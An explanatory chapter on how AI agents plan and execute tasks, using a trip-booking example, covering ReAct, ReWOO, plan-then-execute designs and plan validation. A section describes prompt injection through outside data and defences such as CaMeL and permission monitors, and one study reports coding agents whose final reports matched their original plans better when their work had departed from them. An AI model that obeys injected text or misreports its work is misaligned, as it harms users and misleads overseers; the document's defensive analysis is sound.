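Ginsberg excluded plans that call the planner by requiring primitive actions. He pointed out that if one of the actions in the table is "plan", the table only stores plans the robot already has, and the planning itself still happens elsewhere. A less strict rule would limit the number of calls. If a plan may call the planner once, and the new plan may not call it again, the system can revise its plan only once.

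Deciding which calls to exclude is harder, since many programs have good reasons to call a language model. The trip program might use one to extract the price from a hotel's email, which fills in a detail. If it uses the model to determine whether the hotel has confirmed or refused the booking, the answer selects one of two branches that the planner has already written. If it runs code that the model writes in response to the call, the model is planning.

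A program that repeatedly has a model choose its next step from a fixed menu is still an acting agent, though one with a limited set of actions. AutoGPT chose from only twenty commands at each step, but that allows 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, sequences of ten commands, even before the model fills in what to search for or write.

Forbidding calls to one particular model is also not enough. When the user in the paperclip story does this, the model suggests getting another model to write the script. To make the ban hold, a designer has to block every route to something that can plan, including other models on the internet and code generated during the run. Liang and colleagues' check for `eval` blocks one such route, but it would not have stopped a permitted function from calling a model to get the next step.

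### What computes the response?

A practical test is to imagine an observation that nobody foresaw, such as a notice on the booking website that the airline went out of business overnight. One can then ask what computes the response and whether it was fixed before the run.

| Kind of plan | What computes the response | Fixed before the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Nothing, and the next step follows regardless | Yes |
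| List with checks | A check, which can only stop the run | Yes |
| Conditional plan | The executor follows a matching branch or a default | Yes |
| Universal plan stored as a table | The executor looks up the action | Yes |
| Program with loops and branches | Code written in advance | Usually |
| Program that asks a model to pick a branch | The model, from the listed branches | The options are, but the choice isn't |
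| CodeAct | Code until the program ends, then the model | Only until the program ends |
| Paperclip script | Code that the model writes during the run | No |
| Plan with "ask the planner again" | The planner | No |
| Acting agent | The planner | No |

The stored table may respond badly to the bankruptcy. The sensors might register it only as "no seats available", and the plan would then send the traveller by train without asking for a refund. But someone could have found that response by reading the table the day before. To learn how the acting agent would respond, they would have had to describe the bankruptcy to the planner and run it.

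A plan is fixed in the relevant sense only if its responses have been worked out before the run. If a planner always gives the same output for the same input, its response to the bankruptcy is determined before the run, like the answer to a long multiplication, but it doesn't exist anywhere until the planner computes it. By this standard, Jonsson and Backstrom's small universal plan belongs with the acting agent, even though it would produce the same actions as the table.

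Programs are the least clear case. The trip program could include a route finder that searches timetables and returns a connection through three cities that nobody had considered. Such a program contains a small planner, so its response isn't fixed the way a written branch is. The first question is still useful, because a route finder can only return routes, whereas a language model asked for code could return almost anything. The table also applies only if the executor adds nothing of its own, which is unlikely if the plan tells a person or a language model to "sort out any problems with the booking".

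## How much is decided by whatever carries out the steps?

Even a fixed list leaves some choices to its executor. Step 4 of the trip plan, "book a hotel", doesn't settle which hotel, at what price or with which card. The granularity of a plan is how finely it specifies its steps, and the executor's discretion consists of the choices that remain. The planner could have written the hotel step at any of three levels:

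| Step as written | What the executor still decides |
|---|---|
| Arrange a hotel | The district, the price, the cancellation terms, the website, the card, and whether a rented flat would do |
| Book a room under 150 euros near the station | What counts as near, whether the limit includes tax, which suitable room to take, the cancellation terms, the website and the card |
| `book(hotel=2217, room="single", arrive="3 Nov", nights=2, card="blue")` | Nothing |

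Suppose 400 hotels in the city have free rooms, and 30 of them are cheap enough and close enough to the station. The executor chooses among 400 hotels at the first level and 30 at the second, and has only one option at the third. If hotel 2217 fills up, an executor at the first two levels can book another, while the exact call returns an error. The exact call also requires more work from the planner, which must search the hotels before writing it.

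### Refining tasks into steps

In hierarchical task network planning, these levels are stages of one process. The planner starts with a task and a library of methods, each of which breaks a task into smaller ones. One method for "Arrange a hotel" might be to search for rooms, choose one and book it, and another might be to ask a friend for a spare bed. The planner picks a method that suits the situation, replaces the task with its subtasks, and continues until every task is primitive, meaning the executor can carry it out directly. If a method leads to a dead end, the planner goes back and tries another.

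Whether a task is primitive depends on the executor. A human travel agent can act on "book a room near the station", whereas a script needs the exact call. A planner that stops refining early therefore leaves the rest to the executor.

Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, point out that ready-made subplans are very hard to write. Each subplan in a library has a kind of contract specifying what it needs and what it achieves, so the planner can ignore its details. But the subplan must then fulfil that contract whatever the circumstances. For example, a subplan that guarantees a hotel room must find one even when a trade fair has filled the city.

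Robot builders divide the work in a similar way. Erann Gat's 1998 chapter "On Three-Layer Architectures" describes a common design. The top layer does slow work such as planning. The middle layer selects which skill to use at each moment, and the bottom layer runs the skills as fast feedback loops between sensors and motors. If the plan contains the step "go to the kitchen", the bottom layer steers around the chairs without involving the planner. Gat wanted skills to detect their own failures, so that the middle layer could try something else if the kitchen door was locked.

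### Instructions for a sensible reader

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, argued that people use plans as a resource when they act, but that plans do not control the action. *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), which became a book in 1987, opens with a contrast from the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it, while a navigator from Truk, a group of Pacific islands, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, waves and stars. A chapter from a later edition, *Plans* (2012), begins with Gladwin's remark that the European can carry out his steps "almost mechanically". Suchman doubted that anyone acts so mechanically. In her view, people deal with circumstances as they arise and often reconstruct their actions afterwards as the orderly following of a plan.

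Agre and Chapman distinguished two uses of plans. If a plan is a program, a simple executor performs each step and returns control to the planner when it gets into trouble. As they put it, "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb." If a plan is a communication, the executor interprets it the way a person interprets directions, and may depart from the wording where that makes sense.

Agre gave three people who didn't know the area a single sentence of directions for the walk of about three blocks from his flat in Boston to the subway, and all three found the station. He named Essex Street, which had no sign near the crossing. He told them to turn left up the hill but left out a short detour around a fence. He also told them to take the first right, and they had to recognise that this didn't mean a driveway or a car park. A program for the same walk would have had to cover all these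 details.

Agre and Chapman also filmed people playing video games together. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other often didn't turn at once, because there was a wall in the way or a monster to shoot first. Neither player regarded this as disobedience. An executor can also use opportunities that the planner didn't foresee. Someone going to the kitchen for a pen may see one on a desk outside the door and take it, while a program executing the plan without feedback would continue to the kitchen.

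Three walkers and some video recordings can't show that all plans work like this, and Agre and Chapman called their ideas starting points. But the view has become easier to test, since a language model can act on "book a room near the station" without a definition of "near". It may still misjudge what the traveller meant, because a twenty-minute walk is near enough for some people but perhaps not for someone with two suitcases.

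### An agent for each step

Designers of language-model systems can choose between these two kinds of executor, or something in between. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes three executors. The simplest is a for loop that calls a ready-made function for each step. A more flexible one uses a small language model to turn a step written in ordinary language into the right function call. The most capable runs a full agent for each step, using the ReAct pattern, in which a model reasons, acts, sees the result and then reasons again.

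With the third kind, the list can stay open-loop while the hotel agent searches three websites, finds its first choice full, and tries four more hotels before it succeeds. Because the agent keeps pursuing a room, much of the system's agency may be in the executor. In the extreme case, the plan has one step, "book the trip", and the executor is an ordinary acting agent with a very short plan.

This weakens the argument that a separate planner makes the system safer. A person who approves a plan of five coarse steps has approved booking a hotel, but the executor chooses which hotel after she has finished reviewing the plan. Dividing the task still limits what each executor pursues. An agent that knows only about the hotel step won't look for another flight, however persistently it searches for a room.

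That limit is easy to lose, for example if the designer also tells the hotel agent about the whole trip. The agent may then notice that the flight payment failed and decide not to book a room. The traveller might want exactly that, but an observation has now changed which steps happen. To keep the list open-loop, the designer must either withhold the wider goal or make sure the executor can't act on it.

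### Do language models follow their own plans?

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested how much structure a plan keeps when a general-purpose executor receives it. They used three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, on four sets of tasks:

- ALFWorld, 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation
- Mind2Web, 1,341 tasks on websites
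- WebArena, another 204 website tasks
- SWE-bench Verified, the 500 software problems described earlier

In the first condition, a ReAct agent worked without an explicit plan. In the second, the model chose one of four types of plan and wrote one, which the same ReAct agent received in its prompt. In the third, the model again chose a type, but a fixed rule then passed the task to an executor built for that type. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps, and its executor may look at results only to work out how to do the current step. A sequential plan can change after each step, and a hierarchical plan breaks the task into subtasks. A search plan contains several alternative plans. Its executor tries each from a fresh start, and a model picks the best result.

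A rule-based program measured faithfulness in the second condition by matching the written steps to the agent's actions. A run passed only if the program matched every step in the written order, though the agent could take other actions in between. The pass rate ranged from 12% for Gemma on SWE-bench to 68% for DeepSeek on WebArena. The summary's range of 22–45% for the other three benchmarks leaves out Gemma's 12%.

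Both models followed longer plans less often. On the household tasks, DeepSeek followed 37% of plans with four or five steps and 21% of those with six or seven, which is close to the expected result if each step independently had an 80% chance of being followed. Gemma's rate fell from 50% to 5%, whereas it would have fallen only to 36% if each step had the same independent chance of being followed in longer plans as in shorter ones.

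These pass rates are rough. Two people judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on 71. Their kappa was 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's agreement with each of them was about as low. It can be hard to say whether an agent has followed a plan. In one run, the plan was to fetch two pillows one at a time, but the agent tried to take both as soon as it found them on an armchair, then had to come back for the second. Agre and Chapman might call that trying to use an opportunity.

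The executors built for a particular type of plan did not go through this test. Oota and colleagues counted them as faithful by construction, because they take the steps in order. The comparison between executors therefore rests on how many tasks they solved. The table gives percentages for three of the benchmarks, since no executor solved more than 15% of the Mind2Web tasks in a single run:

| Tasks | Model | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Executor for the chosen type | Always a fixed list | Always sequential |
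|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 55.6 | 63.3 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 53.5 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 55.0 | 66.2 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 11.2 | 15.3 | 56.0 | 51.5 | 55.0 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 37.2 | 39.5 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen | 17.9 | 22.3 | 31.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma | 12.7 | 12.6 | 25.7 | 24.7 | 17.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 45.5 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 37.2 | 38.9 |
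| WebArena | Qwen | 33.2 | 33.8 | 40.4 | 36.4 | 31.5 |
| WebArena | Gemma | 31.8 | 30.4 | 43.2 | 29.0 | 36.4 |

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference, while passing the task to a matching executor helped in eight of the nine rows. The paper's most prominent result is a larger rise, from 48% to 92% for DeepSeek on the household tasks, but the 92% comes from always using search. Extra attempts explain only part of that rise, since running the agent three times without a plan and letting the same judge choose among the runs gave 53%. But search needs a fresh start for each attempt, so it doesn't suit tasks like booking a trip, where each attempt spends real money.

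The fixed-list column is the most relevant to open-loop execution. The fixed-list executor did better than the free agent with a plan in seven of the nine rows, though sometimes by only about a point, and better than the sequential executor in three. Restricting the executor evidently didn't lower scores much on these tasks. But the executors also differed in their prompts and in how often they called the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discretion.

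An executor that takes steps in order may not finish them. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's fixed-list executor completed an average of 1.4 out of 4.8 steps and finished the whole list in 1% of tasks, yet it solved 37% of the problems. It probably often fixed the bug while it was nominally still on an early step. If so, the list was open-loop, but most of the work happened inside one or two of its steps.

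### Coarse plans and free agents

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied a coarser plan that people had written. The plan is part of SWE-agent, a wrapper for software problems, and has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, edit the code and check the result. The model is told to follow these phases, but nothing enforces them. In 21,120 runs, four models followed the plan differently. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, while Devstral-small followed the order closely but added phases of its own.

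Models solved more problems with the standard plan than without one, and repeating it every five steps improved both compliance and success. They did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Removing a phase reduced performance even when the model usually ignored that phase, so a plan can influence an executor that doesn't follow it exactly. This roughly fits Suchman's idea of a plan as a resource.

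*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) tested Suchman's ideas on records of real developers using coding agents. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, the agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps. How far a session departed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code. The measure sorts everything into six types of action, such as reading and writing, so it can miss a skipped step if the agent took the same type of action elsewhere.

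The same agents often wrote plans at two levels. Their task lists followed the user's request, while the plans in their messages covered the next few changes to the code, and the two overlapped little. Anyone checking whether an agent followed "the plan" may first have to decide which plan to use. The agents' final reports also resembled the original plan more closely when the work had departed from it. A traveller who gives her executor discretion should therefore check the bookings as well as the executor's account of them.

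### How finely should a planner write?

Fine-grained steps limit the executor's discretion, but they break more easily because they depend on more details staying the same. Suppose the whole trip takes 25 exact calls, and each has a 2% chance of failing because something has changed since the planner wrote it. A script then completes about 60% of trips. If the planner provides five coarse steps and the executor can work around nine failures in ten, the executor completes about 95%. But it also makes nearly one successful workaround for every two trips without anyone's approval.

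The fine plan is also five times as long, which matters if a person has to read and approve it. The coarse plan is quicker to read partly because it contains less information about what will happen.

A planner can specify some steps in more detail than others. It could specify the card and the exact amount for the flight, where a mistake is expensive, and leave the hotel search to the executor. It can also set limits without making the choice, for example "book any room under 150 euros within 500 metres of the station, and stop if there is none". The executor can still choose among the rooms that meet these limits, and the booking function can refuse a higher price whatever the executor decides.

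Del Rosario and colleagues also recommend limiting the executor to the tools that the current step requires. For example, an agent booking a hotel can't cancel the flight to get a cheaper night if it has no access to the airline's website. It could still choose a bad room, such as one above a nightclub, unless someone had ruled that out.

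## How do language-model systems that plan first and then execute work?

The ReAct pattern can run a small agent inside each step of a plan, but it began as a way to carry out whole tasks without a separate plan. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a language model alternate between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the result. A thought changes nothing in the world, but it stays in the prompt and can influence the next action. For the trip, the model might write that it needs a morning flight, search, find only evening flights, and then consider travelling a day earlier. ReAct is closed-loop throughout because every result can change what the model does next.

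Yao and colleagues tested ReAct, in which a model both writes out its thoughts and looks things up, on Google's PaLM-540B. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, the model answered 27.4% correctly with ReAct, 25.7% when it acted without writing thoughts, and 29.4% when it reasoned without looking anything up. On Fever, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, the corresponding figures were 60.9%, 58.9% and 56.3%. Adding lookups to reasoning therefore improved accuracy on Fever but slightly reduced it on HotpotQA.

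Letting the model look up information, as ReAct does, changed the kinds of mistakes it made more than its score. In a sample of wrong answers to HotpotQA questions, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures without lookups and none with ReAct. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, and the model often got stuck repeating the same thought and action. AutoGPT's users ran into the same kind of loop a year later.

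ReAct did much better on household tasks and online shopping, beating systems trained for those tasks by 34 and 10 percentage points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes such results mainly to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, rather than to the alternation of reasoning and action. That criticism concerns the written thoughts, so it doesn't show that the model could have done the tasks without seeing the results of its actions.

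### Planning every call in advance

ReWOO, short for "reasoning without observation", removes the results from the planning. In the design that Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, described, a planner writes all the tool calls at once and uses placeholders for results that don't exist yet. A worker then makes the calls and fills in the placeholders. Finally, a solver reads the plan and the results and writes the answer. Part of the trip might look like this:

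```
#E1 = search_flights("London to Lisbon, 3 November")
#E2 = ask_model("Which is the cheapest direct flight?", #E1)
#E3 = reserve(#E2)
#E4 = pay(#E3, card="blue")
```

The placeholders do the same job as "the flight found in step 1" in the original trip plan, so the tool calls run open-loop.

The main attraction of planning first in 2023 was that it used fewer input tokens. A ReAct agent sends the model its instructions and the whole history again at every step. If the instructions and the question take P tokens and each step adds t tokens, a task with k steps needs kP + tk(k − 1)/2 input tokens. ReWOO needs about 2P + kt, because it calls the planner once and the solver once. With P = 1,000 and t = 200, five steps take 7,000 tokens with ReAct and 3,000 with ReWOO, while twenty steps take 58,000 with ReAct and 6,000 with ReWOO.

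On six public benchmarks with GPT-3.5, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct. On HotpotQA, it cut the cost of a thousand questions from $19.59 to $3.97 and raised accuracy from 40.8% to 42.4%. Xu and colleagues report an average absolute accuracy gain of 4.4% over the six benchmarks. Their table shows a rise from 58.3% to 60.9%, or 2.6 percentage points, so the 4.4% looks like a relative improvement. On three of the six benchmarks, the same model did better with no tools than with either method, so these tests measured question answering more than acting.

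When Xu and colleagues made every tool return "No evidence found", ReWOO's accuracy on HotpotQA fell to 13.2% and ReAct's fell to zero, even though only ReAct could respond to the failure. In failed runs, ReAct often alternated between two tools until it ran out of room in its prompt. ReWOO always finished its plan, and its solver could then answer from what the model already knew.

The design works badly when the steps depend on what is in the environment. Xu and colleagues give the example of a household task, putting a vase in a safe. The planner doesn't know which of 26 other places in the room might hold a vase, so it has to write steps for all of them. An agent that looked as it went would check 13 or 14 places on average, if a single vase was equally likely to be in any of them.

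### Plans that don't stay fixed

Many systems that developers call "plan and execute" run open-loop until a step fails, then become closed-loop by replanning in response to the failure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three phases for the pattern: generate a full plan, execute the steps, and replan if execution fails. The guide by Del Rosario and colleagues covers three popular agent frameworks and highlights the support for replanning in one of them, LangGraph.

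So a user can't tell from the name whether the plan they approved is the one that will run. A replanner also has to read the results of earlier steps, which may include text from people the traveller has never heard of.

### Why fix the plan before reading anything?

Prompt injection is text in outside data that a model treats as instructions. A language model receives the user's request and a web page as one stream of text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of the stream and not in another. A ReAct agent reads each result before it chooses its next action, so outside text could influence every later choice.

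Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees. In one of the strictest, the model picks from a set of predefined actions and never sees the results. In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. The results can supply values for later calls but can't change the list.

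For example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. The plan consists of two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to the boss's address. Text in the calendar can affect the body of the email, but it can't add a third call or change the address.

To apply this to the trip, the planner receives only the traveller's request and a description of the available tools. It writes five calls before any of them runs:

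| Call | What the plan fixes | What outside data can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | The route and the date | Nothing |
| Reserve a flight | That one reservation follows the search | Which flight |
| Pay | The card and a limit of 300 euros | The amount, up to the limit |
| Book a hotel | The dates and a limit of 150 euros a night | Which hotel |
| Send the itinerary | The traveller's address | The text |

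The executor makes these calls in this order whatever the search returns. The program's structure provides this protection, so it holds even if outside text easily misleads the model that reads the results. It does depend on the traveller's own request being trustworthy, since the planner has to follow that request.

As the last column shows, outside data can still affect the values that the executor of a fixed plan passes to permitted actions. A designer can reduce the number of these values by having the planner fix more of them in advance, as with the card and the address, but this makes the plan more brittle.

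This protection makes it harder to recover from problems like the declined card. If the executor passes the bank's message to the planner and asks for a new plan, the planner reads outside text and the guarantee no longer holds. A designer could compromise by passing back only an answer in a narrow format. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use this idea in another of their designs, where a model that reads an untrusted file may return only a yes or no, or a number. A planner that learns only that the payment failed can still write a useful new plan, though it won't know why the bank refused the card.

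### A program instead of a list

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include a booking assistant among their ten case studies. They match it to two more elaborate designs rather than the plain list. Both designs separate the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. Simon Willison proposed this separation in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools.

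CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, combines this separation with a written program. For the first part of the trip, the program might be:

```
pages = search_flights("London", "Lisbon", "3 Nov")
flight = ask_reader("Find the cheapest direct flight",
                    pages, output=FlightNumber)
booking = reserve(flight)
pay(booking, card="blue", limit=300)
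```

Based on Willison's explanation, the system would handle the trip as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the traveller's request and writes the whole program in a restricted version of Python. It never sees what the tools return.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. At `ask_reader` it calls the quarantined model, whose answer must have the form of a flight number.
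3. The interpreter records where each value came from. It tags `pages` as outside data, and because it computed `flight` from `pages`, `flight` gets the same tag. The tags, which CaMeL's designers call capabilities, can also record who may read a value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy might let `reserve` accept a flight from outside data but let the itinerary go only to an address from the traveller's own request. If a call doesn't meet the policy, the interpreter can block it or ask her to approve it.

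The first two steps protect the order of actions, as Willison's original design did. Steps three and four address the values, which that design did not. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which expresses CaMeL's design in a small formal language, notes that the design's tags cover every value that outside data might have influenced, including some that it didn't.

A strict policy will sometimes block a harmless step, and a system that asks for approval each time may lead users to click "yes" without reading. Someone also has to write a policy for every tool and keep it up to date.

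### How many tasks does CaMeL still complete?

Most of the evidence comes from *AgentDojo*, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks, such as managing email or making travel bookings, and 629 security tests with instructions injected into outside data. There is little disagreement that CaMeL stops nearly all of the attacks, but estimates of how much it reduces performance on ordinary tasks vary widely.

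*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the approach to systems of several agents, calls the loss "comparatively modest". *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an agent without it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67%, but its reference for that figure points to a different paper.

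*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much less favourable result. It tested an adapted version of CaMeL, and none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own defence, which keeps the step-by-step loop, completed 59 and let a small share of attacks through. SecureClaw's designers had a reason to want this result, and adapting a rival system can easily make it perform worse.

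The choice of model probably explains part of the spread. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested five newer models with CaMeL and other defences that work outside the model. One combination of model and defence completed 26% of the ordinary tasks, and another completed 67%. A CaMeL score is therefore hard to interpret without the same model's score without the defence.

Some failures happen because the request doesn't contain enough information to write the plan, however skilled the model is. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to reply to an email with a named file. The agent may discover only during the task that it has to search a drive and inspect several candidate files. In another example, a website sends a login code to the user's mailbox and tells the agent to fetch it and enter it on a confirmation page. The agent has to follow these instructions to do what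 the user wants, even though they come from outside data.

One alternative keeps the ordinary agent loop but sets permissions in advance instead of steps. Before the run, a model that sees only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools lists which tools the task may use, what kinds of values they may be given, and how often they may be called. A monitor then checks every call against this list. If the agent needs something that isn't on it, a separate model decides whether the user's request justifies it. On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, this reduced the rate of successful attacks from 21.2% to zero and lowered the task completion rate by only two percentage points.

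Li and colleagues also measured running time on a subset of tasks. Their system took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, and CaMeL took 12.95 times as long. They too were comparing their own design with a rival, but the results still show that a fixed plan isn't automatically fast, even though most of the planning happens at the start.

### Operating a screen from a written plan

An agent that uses a website normally looks at the screen before every action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried to do the same work from a plan that a model writes without seeing the screen.

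The planner has to prepare for whatever might be on the screen. For each part of the task, it writes code that has a second model describe the screen, checks the description against a prediction, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and clicks only if they match. Otherwise the program follows another branch. These plans are conditional, so their execution is closed-loop. The average plan had 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for an AgentDojo task.

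Foerster and colleagues used OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as a web browser and a spreadsheet. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 37.7% of them without isolation, or 139 tasks. The benchmark counts 30 tasks as successes automatically, which leaves 109. The number of tasks on which they then tested the isolated version is also 109, and the same arithmetic works for the two smaller models. The first column below is therefore almost certainly the number of tasks that each model could complete in the normal way:

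| Model that reads the screen | Tasks | Completed from a plan, first try | Within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |
| OpenCUA | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |

According to the paper's summary, the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure allows five tries per task. On the first try, Claude completed only 28% of the tasks it had completed as a normal agent. Extra tries help only if someone can tell which one succeeded and undo the others, which is easy on a benchmark but not when each try buys a real flight. However, the comparison favours the normal agent because it uses only tasks that agent had already completed, some of which it might fail if it tried again.

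The summary also reports an improvement of up to 19% for small models. Within three tries, UI-TARS completed 107 of the 369 tasks with a written plan and 90 without one. With the plan, it completed 81 on its first try. A much larger model could also write the plan, and Foerster and colleagues found that the planner mattered more than the model reading the screen. On a smaller set of 17 tasks, the system completed 12 with GPT-5's plans and 10 with those of the next best model. This gives some support to the prediction in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL will reduce performance less as models get better at planning and writing code.

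Foerster and colleagues also tried the same idea with Fides, a Microsoft system that calls the planner again at every step but hides the contents of the results from it. Fides completed 20 of the 60 UI-TARS tasks on the first try and 40 within five tries, about as many as CaMeL completed within five. It used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL. Calling the planner at every step evidently helps little if the planner can't see the results.

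The screen also makes CaMeL's policies hard to apply. A policy can check who will receive an email, but a click could confirm a booking or cancel it, and its coordinates alone don't show which. Foerster and colleagues therefore left the policies out. Without them, outside data can affect where the program clicks and which branches it follows, but can't add an action that the planner didn't write.

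### Are fixed plans faster, cheaper or better?

Del Rosario and colleagues argue that planning first is faster and cheaper than ReAct on long tasks and often leads to better reasoning, but they don't measure any of this. Recent comparisons support the claim about speed best. *KAIJU* (2026) ran a planned mode and a ReAct mode through the same system with the same tools:

| Type of query | Planned | ReAct |
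|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 6.3 s | 11.3 s |
| Complex | 9.5 s | 28.9 s |
| Computational | 25.2 s | 43.7 s |

The planned mode also reviews its results, so this isn't a test of pure open-loop execution. Part of the difference comes from giving that review to a smaller model. ReAct can't divide the work this way because one model does everything in a single conversation.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), the choice of model affected cost far more than the choice between planning and reacting. A plan-and-execute agent cost $1.24, while a ReAct agent running on GPT-4 cost $2.87. But the plan-and-execute agent used just 18% fewer tokens, and it used GPT-4 for only 15% of them and the cheaper o3 for the rest. A ReAct agent running entirely on o3 cost $0.31 and was faster than the plan-and-execute agent.

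Neither plan-first systems nor acting agents consistently complete more tasks correctly. *Prefix Executability* (2026) compared several methods on airline and retail tasks. With GPT-5.4, a ReAct agent that also had a written plan completed the most tasks correctly, at 51%. With GPT-4.1, Prompt Planning came first, also at 51%, and with Llama 4 these two methods and plain ReAct tied at 18%. Plain ReAct had the most reliable individual steps with both GPT models. The differences may be due to chance. An agent with a plan in its prompt also still sees the result of every action, so it is not executing the plan without feedback.

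Which approach works better depends on the task, and these averages don't show how much. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends planning first when the task is well defined, the tools are known and some steps can run at the same time, and using ReAct when each result determines the next step. Booking a flight and a hotel for fixed dates mostly fits the first case, and finding out why a refund never arrived fits the second. For many other tasks, the guide suggests combining the two, with an overall plan and a ReAct agent inside each step.

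Using an agent to carry out a step of a fixed plan gives up part of the security benefit. Outside text can't add a step to the top-level plan, but an agent booking a hotel, for example, reads web pages and then chooses its next action. Text on those pages can influence it to do anything its tools for that step allow.

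## What can be learned from inspecting the whole plan before it runs?

Fixing a plan in advance also lets people read it. Before spending any money on the trip, the traveller can read all five of the planner's steps, simulate them, compare them with another plan, or reject them.

A reviewer can't inspect all of an acting agent's steps before it runs because the later ones don't exist yet. The agent can show the reviewer its next action and a forecast of what it will do afterwards. The forecast may look exactly like a plan, but the agent can depart from it as soon as a search returns something unexpected.

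This difference matters most when a problem lies in a combination of steps. The plan in the previous section let the executor spend up to 300 euros on the flight and 150 euros a night on the hotel, so a two-night trip could cost 600 euros. If the traveller has only 500 euros, she can see the problem by adding up the limits before the executor pays for anything. Someone who approves an agent's actions one at a time might not see it until the agent is about to book the hotel, after it has paid for the flight.

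Reading a plan can reveal only what is in it, and an executor with discretion may depart from its steps. A plan with many branches may also be too long for anyone to read in full.

### What does it mean for a plan to be good?

A person who approves a plan may be answering any of three questions, and each requires different knowledge:

| Question | What the checker has to know | Example of a plan that fails |
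|---|---|---|
| Is every step permitted? | The rules | The plan charges the flight to a company card that is for staff only |
| Do the steps reach the goal? | The starting situation and what each step does | The plan books the hotel for the wrong week |
| Do the steps have unwanted effects? | Everything they affect that someone cares about | The plan spends the money that the traveller needs for her rent |

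A plan can pass any two of these checks and fail the third. Permission is the easiest to check because a program can compare each step with a list of rules without predicting its results. Unwanted effects are harder to check because there is usually no such list.

In classical planning, whether a plan counts as a solution depends mainly on whether it reaches the goal, so a plan that gets a traveller her trip but spends her rent money still counts.

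### Simulating the steps

Computers can check whether a plan reaches its goal. A well-known program for this is VAL, which Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox described in 2004. It takes a model of the world, a starting state, a goal and a plan. The model lists what must be true before each action (its preconditions) and what the action makes true or false (its effects). VAL can also handle actions that overlap in time, but for a simple list of steps the method is roughly this:

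```
state = starting_state
for step in plan:
    if a precondition of step is false in state:
        report the failed step and stop
    state = state with the effects of step applied
report whether the goal is true in state
```

Suppose paying for a flight requires a reserved seat and a valid card. If the planner put the payment before the reservation, the simulation would stop at the payment and report that no seat had been reserved. With the steps in the right order, it would run to the end, and its final state would show the traveller with a ticket, a room and an itinerary.

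Checking a plan takes little computation because the validator doesn't have to search. A plan of 100 steps with ten preconditions and effects each takes about 1,000 simple operations to check. Finding a plan is much harder, and Bylander proved that it is PSPACE-complete. A check takes long only if the plan is long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, even the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

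The validation result is only as reliable as the model. If the model contains no way for a bank to refuse a valid card, the trip plan will pass validation, but the bank may still decline the payment. A plan that spends the rent money will also pass unless the model includes the rent and requires that the traveller can still pay it. People can keep adding such details, but only those they think of.

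Checking is also harder when nobody knows the starting state. Thirty unknown yes-or-no facts can allow more than a billion starting states. A checker needs only one starting state from which a conformant plan fails to reject it, but may have to rule out failure from all of them to show that the plan works. Sometimes there is a shortcut, as with the part on the tilting tray, where one shrinking list covered every possible orientation.

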